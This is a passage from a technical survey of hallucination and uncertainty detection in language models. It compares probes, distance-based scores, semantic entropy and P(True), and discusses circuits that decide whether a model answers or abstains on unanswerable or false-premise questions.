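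SAPLMA's collapse in the test by Vazhentsev and colleagues is typical of probes. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on RAGTruth, a set of model outputs in which people marked statements that the source text doesn't support. The outputs are answers to questions, summaries and text generated from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, people found unsupported statements in 86% of the data-to-text outputs, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

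A rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712, slightly better than SAPLMA's 0.704. Differences between datasets also explain why the input RMD correlated strongly with quality over all of Ren's datasets but hardly at all within each one. A logistic regression on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.795 over all three tasks but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each one. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, its AUROC fell to 0.514, which is close to chance.

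Scores that need no training are not reliably better. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including some based on the Mahalanobis distance, across four datasets and three open models. High scores were often only weakly linked to unsupported answers, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially with the dataset and the model. Some scores that need a lot of compute ranked the answers much like scores that need less.

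| Signal | What it measures | Labels | Answers generated | Test away from the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | how probable the model finds its answer | none | one | nothing to fit |
| Semantic entropy, EigenScore | disagreement among sampled answers | none | several | nothing to fit |
| P(True), P(IK) | the model's own judgement | none | one at most, plus a short question | nothing to fit |
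| Probe for errors | patterns in hidden states that go with errors | right and wrong answers | one | yes, often near chance |
| MD of averaged embeddings | distance from reference texts | none | none for the input, one for the output | near chance even on the same dataset |
| Token distance with regression | distance from the model's good answers | quality of past answers | one | yes, but only with sequence probability added |
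| NCI, fDBD | how clearly the model prefers its tokens | none, except to tune $k$ | one | no |

Even a signal with nothing to fit needs a threshold, which has to be set on some sample of questions.

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared distance with other signals for summarisation, on models from 2024. There appears to be no such comparison for translation with a current model. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) tests sampling-based scores and P(True) on German and French translations into English, and *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) tests selective generation on the same language pairs with Mistral 7B, but neither shows how well the RMD would do. Ren and colleagues' finding that perplexity and RMD work better together than alone in translation therefore still rests on a model trained only for translation.

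### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

All these scores are meant to predict whether an answer is bad, but some questions have no good answer. A model may get the height of a minor mountain wrong, although a correct answer exists. If someone asks why the Moon produces its own light, any direct explanation is wrong because the premise is false. Wagner argues that one confidence threshold can't handle both cases, and tests this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

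He used SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and sorted the answerable ones by whether the model answered them correctly. He then trained simple classifiers of the same type on two inputs, the probabilities of the answer and the hidden state at the end of the question. His second dataset, CREPE, consists of questions people asked on Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B.

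| Signal | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Hidden state | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| P(IK) | | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | | | 0.54 |
| Words of the question | | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Answer probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, but they hardly distinguish wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on answerability can tell these last two apart, but it scores questions the model gets wrong similarly to those it gets right, even when its training data contain no questions the model gets wrong.

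The hidden state's AUROC of 0.99 on SelfAware overstates how well the model represents whether a question is answerable. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware are often philosophical, so a classifier that sees only the words of the question reaches 0.87. In CREPE, questions with and without false premises come from the same forum and period, and the hidden state's AUROC falls to 0.73. That is still well above the AUROC of the answer probabilities, which is at chance because the model answers questions with false premises as fluently as others.

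When told to look for false premises, Llama 3.1 8B disputed 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the hidden-state probe scored as most suspicious, the model disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones.

He also tested a policy that answers only if a question passes two thresholds, one for answerability and one for confidence. It was allowed to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of those the model would get wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave only 16 correct answers on the test set. The policy kept 12 of them (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a confidence threshold alone and 13 (81%) for a single score learned from both signals. Using both signals is plausibly better than using confidence alone, but 16 answers are too few to establish which way of combining them is better.

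### Policies that read the decision to answer

If hidden states contain information about answerability, it is unclear why models still answer unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They define the commit-abstain margin as the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer minus the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases.

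The final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions. If early components add 6 and later ones subtract 4, the margin is 2 and the model answers. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. During training, a penalty pushed all the gates first open and then shut. The circuit consists of the components whose gates resisted this penalty.

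In ten models from five families, the circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the components. The components that favour answering were generally concentrated in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the margin stayed positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to predict answerability from the contributions of the circuit's components. The table gives averages over ten models and three datasets. HaMI is a probe that uses complete hidden states.

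| Abstention signal | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | 0.513 | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.529 | 55% |
| Equally many components from outside the circuit | 0.757 | 69% |
| Commit-abstain margin | 0.782 | 69% |
| HaMI | 0.838 | 79% |
| Circuit components | 0.864 | 81% |

The near-chance results for INSIDE and semantic entropy fit Wagner's distinction, since both measure disagreement among answers and a model can answer an unanswerable question the same way every time. These scores could still be useful, because the test doesn't cover the errors they were designed to detect, which are wrong answers to answerable questions.

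The circuit policy also abstained on fewer answerable questions than simply following the margin did (13% versus 32%). Its lead over HaMI is modest, so most of the benefit seems to come from reading internal states at all. On two new datasets, the policy was more accurate than the margin in all 24 tests and more accurate than HaMI in 19. This transfer is encouraging but covers only small shifts, because each new dataset resembles one used in training. HotpotQA, like MuSiQue, requires combining several facts, and SelfAware, like KUQ, contains questions without a definite answer.

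### Unfamiliarity as a third reason to abstain

Neither Wagner nor Nguyen and colleagues tested a distance score. Distance from typical questions would probably do poorly at separating CREPE's sound questions from its false-premise ones, because both come from the same source and use similar words. Distance is also a weak guide to wrong answers unless it uses labels marking which past answers were good.

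Unfamiliarity can still be a reason to abstain, because it affects how reliable the other signals are. If a customer pastes a legal contract into a shop's assistant, the model may well summarize it correctly. But the shop has no record of how the model does on contracts, and a confidence threshold set on customer questions may not work for them. Kamath and colleagues found that answers with the same probability were correct far less often on unfamiliar questions. A probe trained to detect errors can drop to chance on unfamiliar inputs.

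This suggests using distance to decide when to rely on the other signals, and sending unfamiliar inputs to a person or a more cautious rule. The hybrid of Vazhentsev and colleagues does roughly this, using sequence probability by itself only when the distance-based score is low. But that score already includes a quality prediction learned from labels. A cleaner test would use a plain input distance as the switch, fit a probe on one set of tasks, and measure whether its errors on new tasks are concentrated among inputs with large distances.
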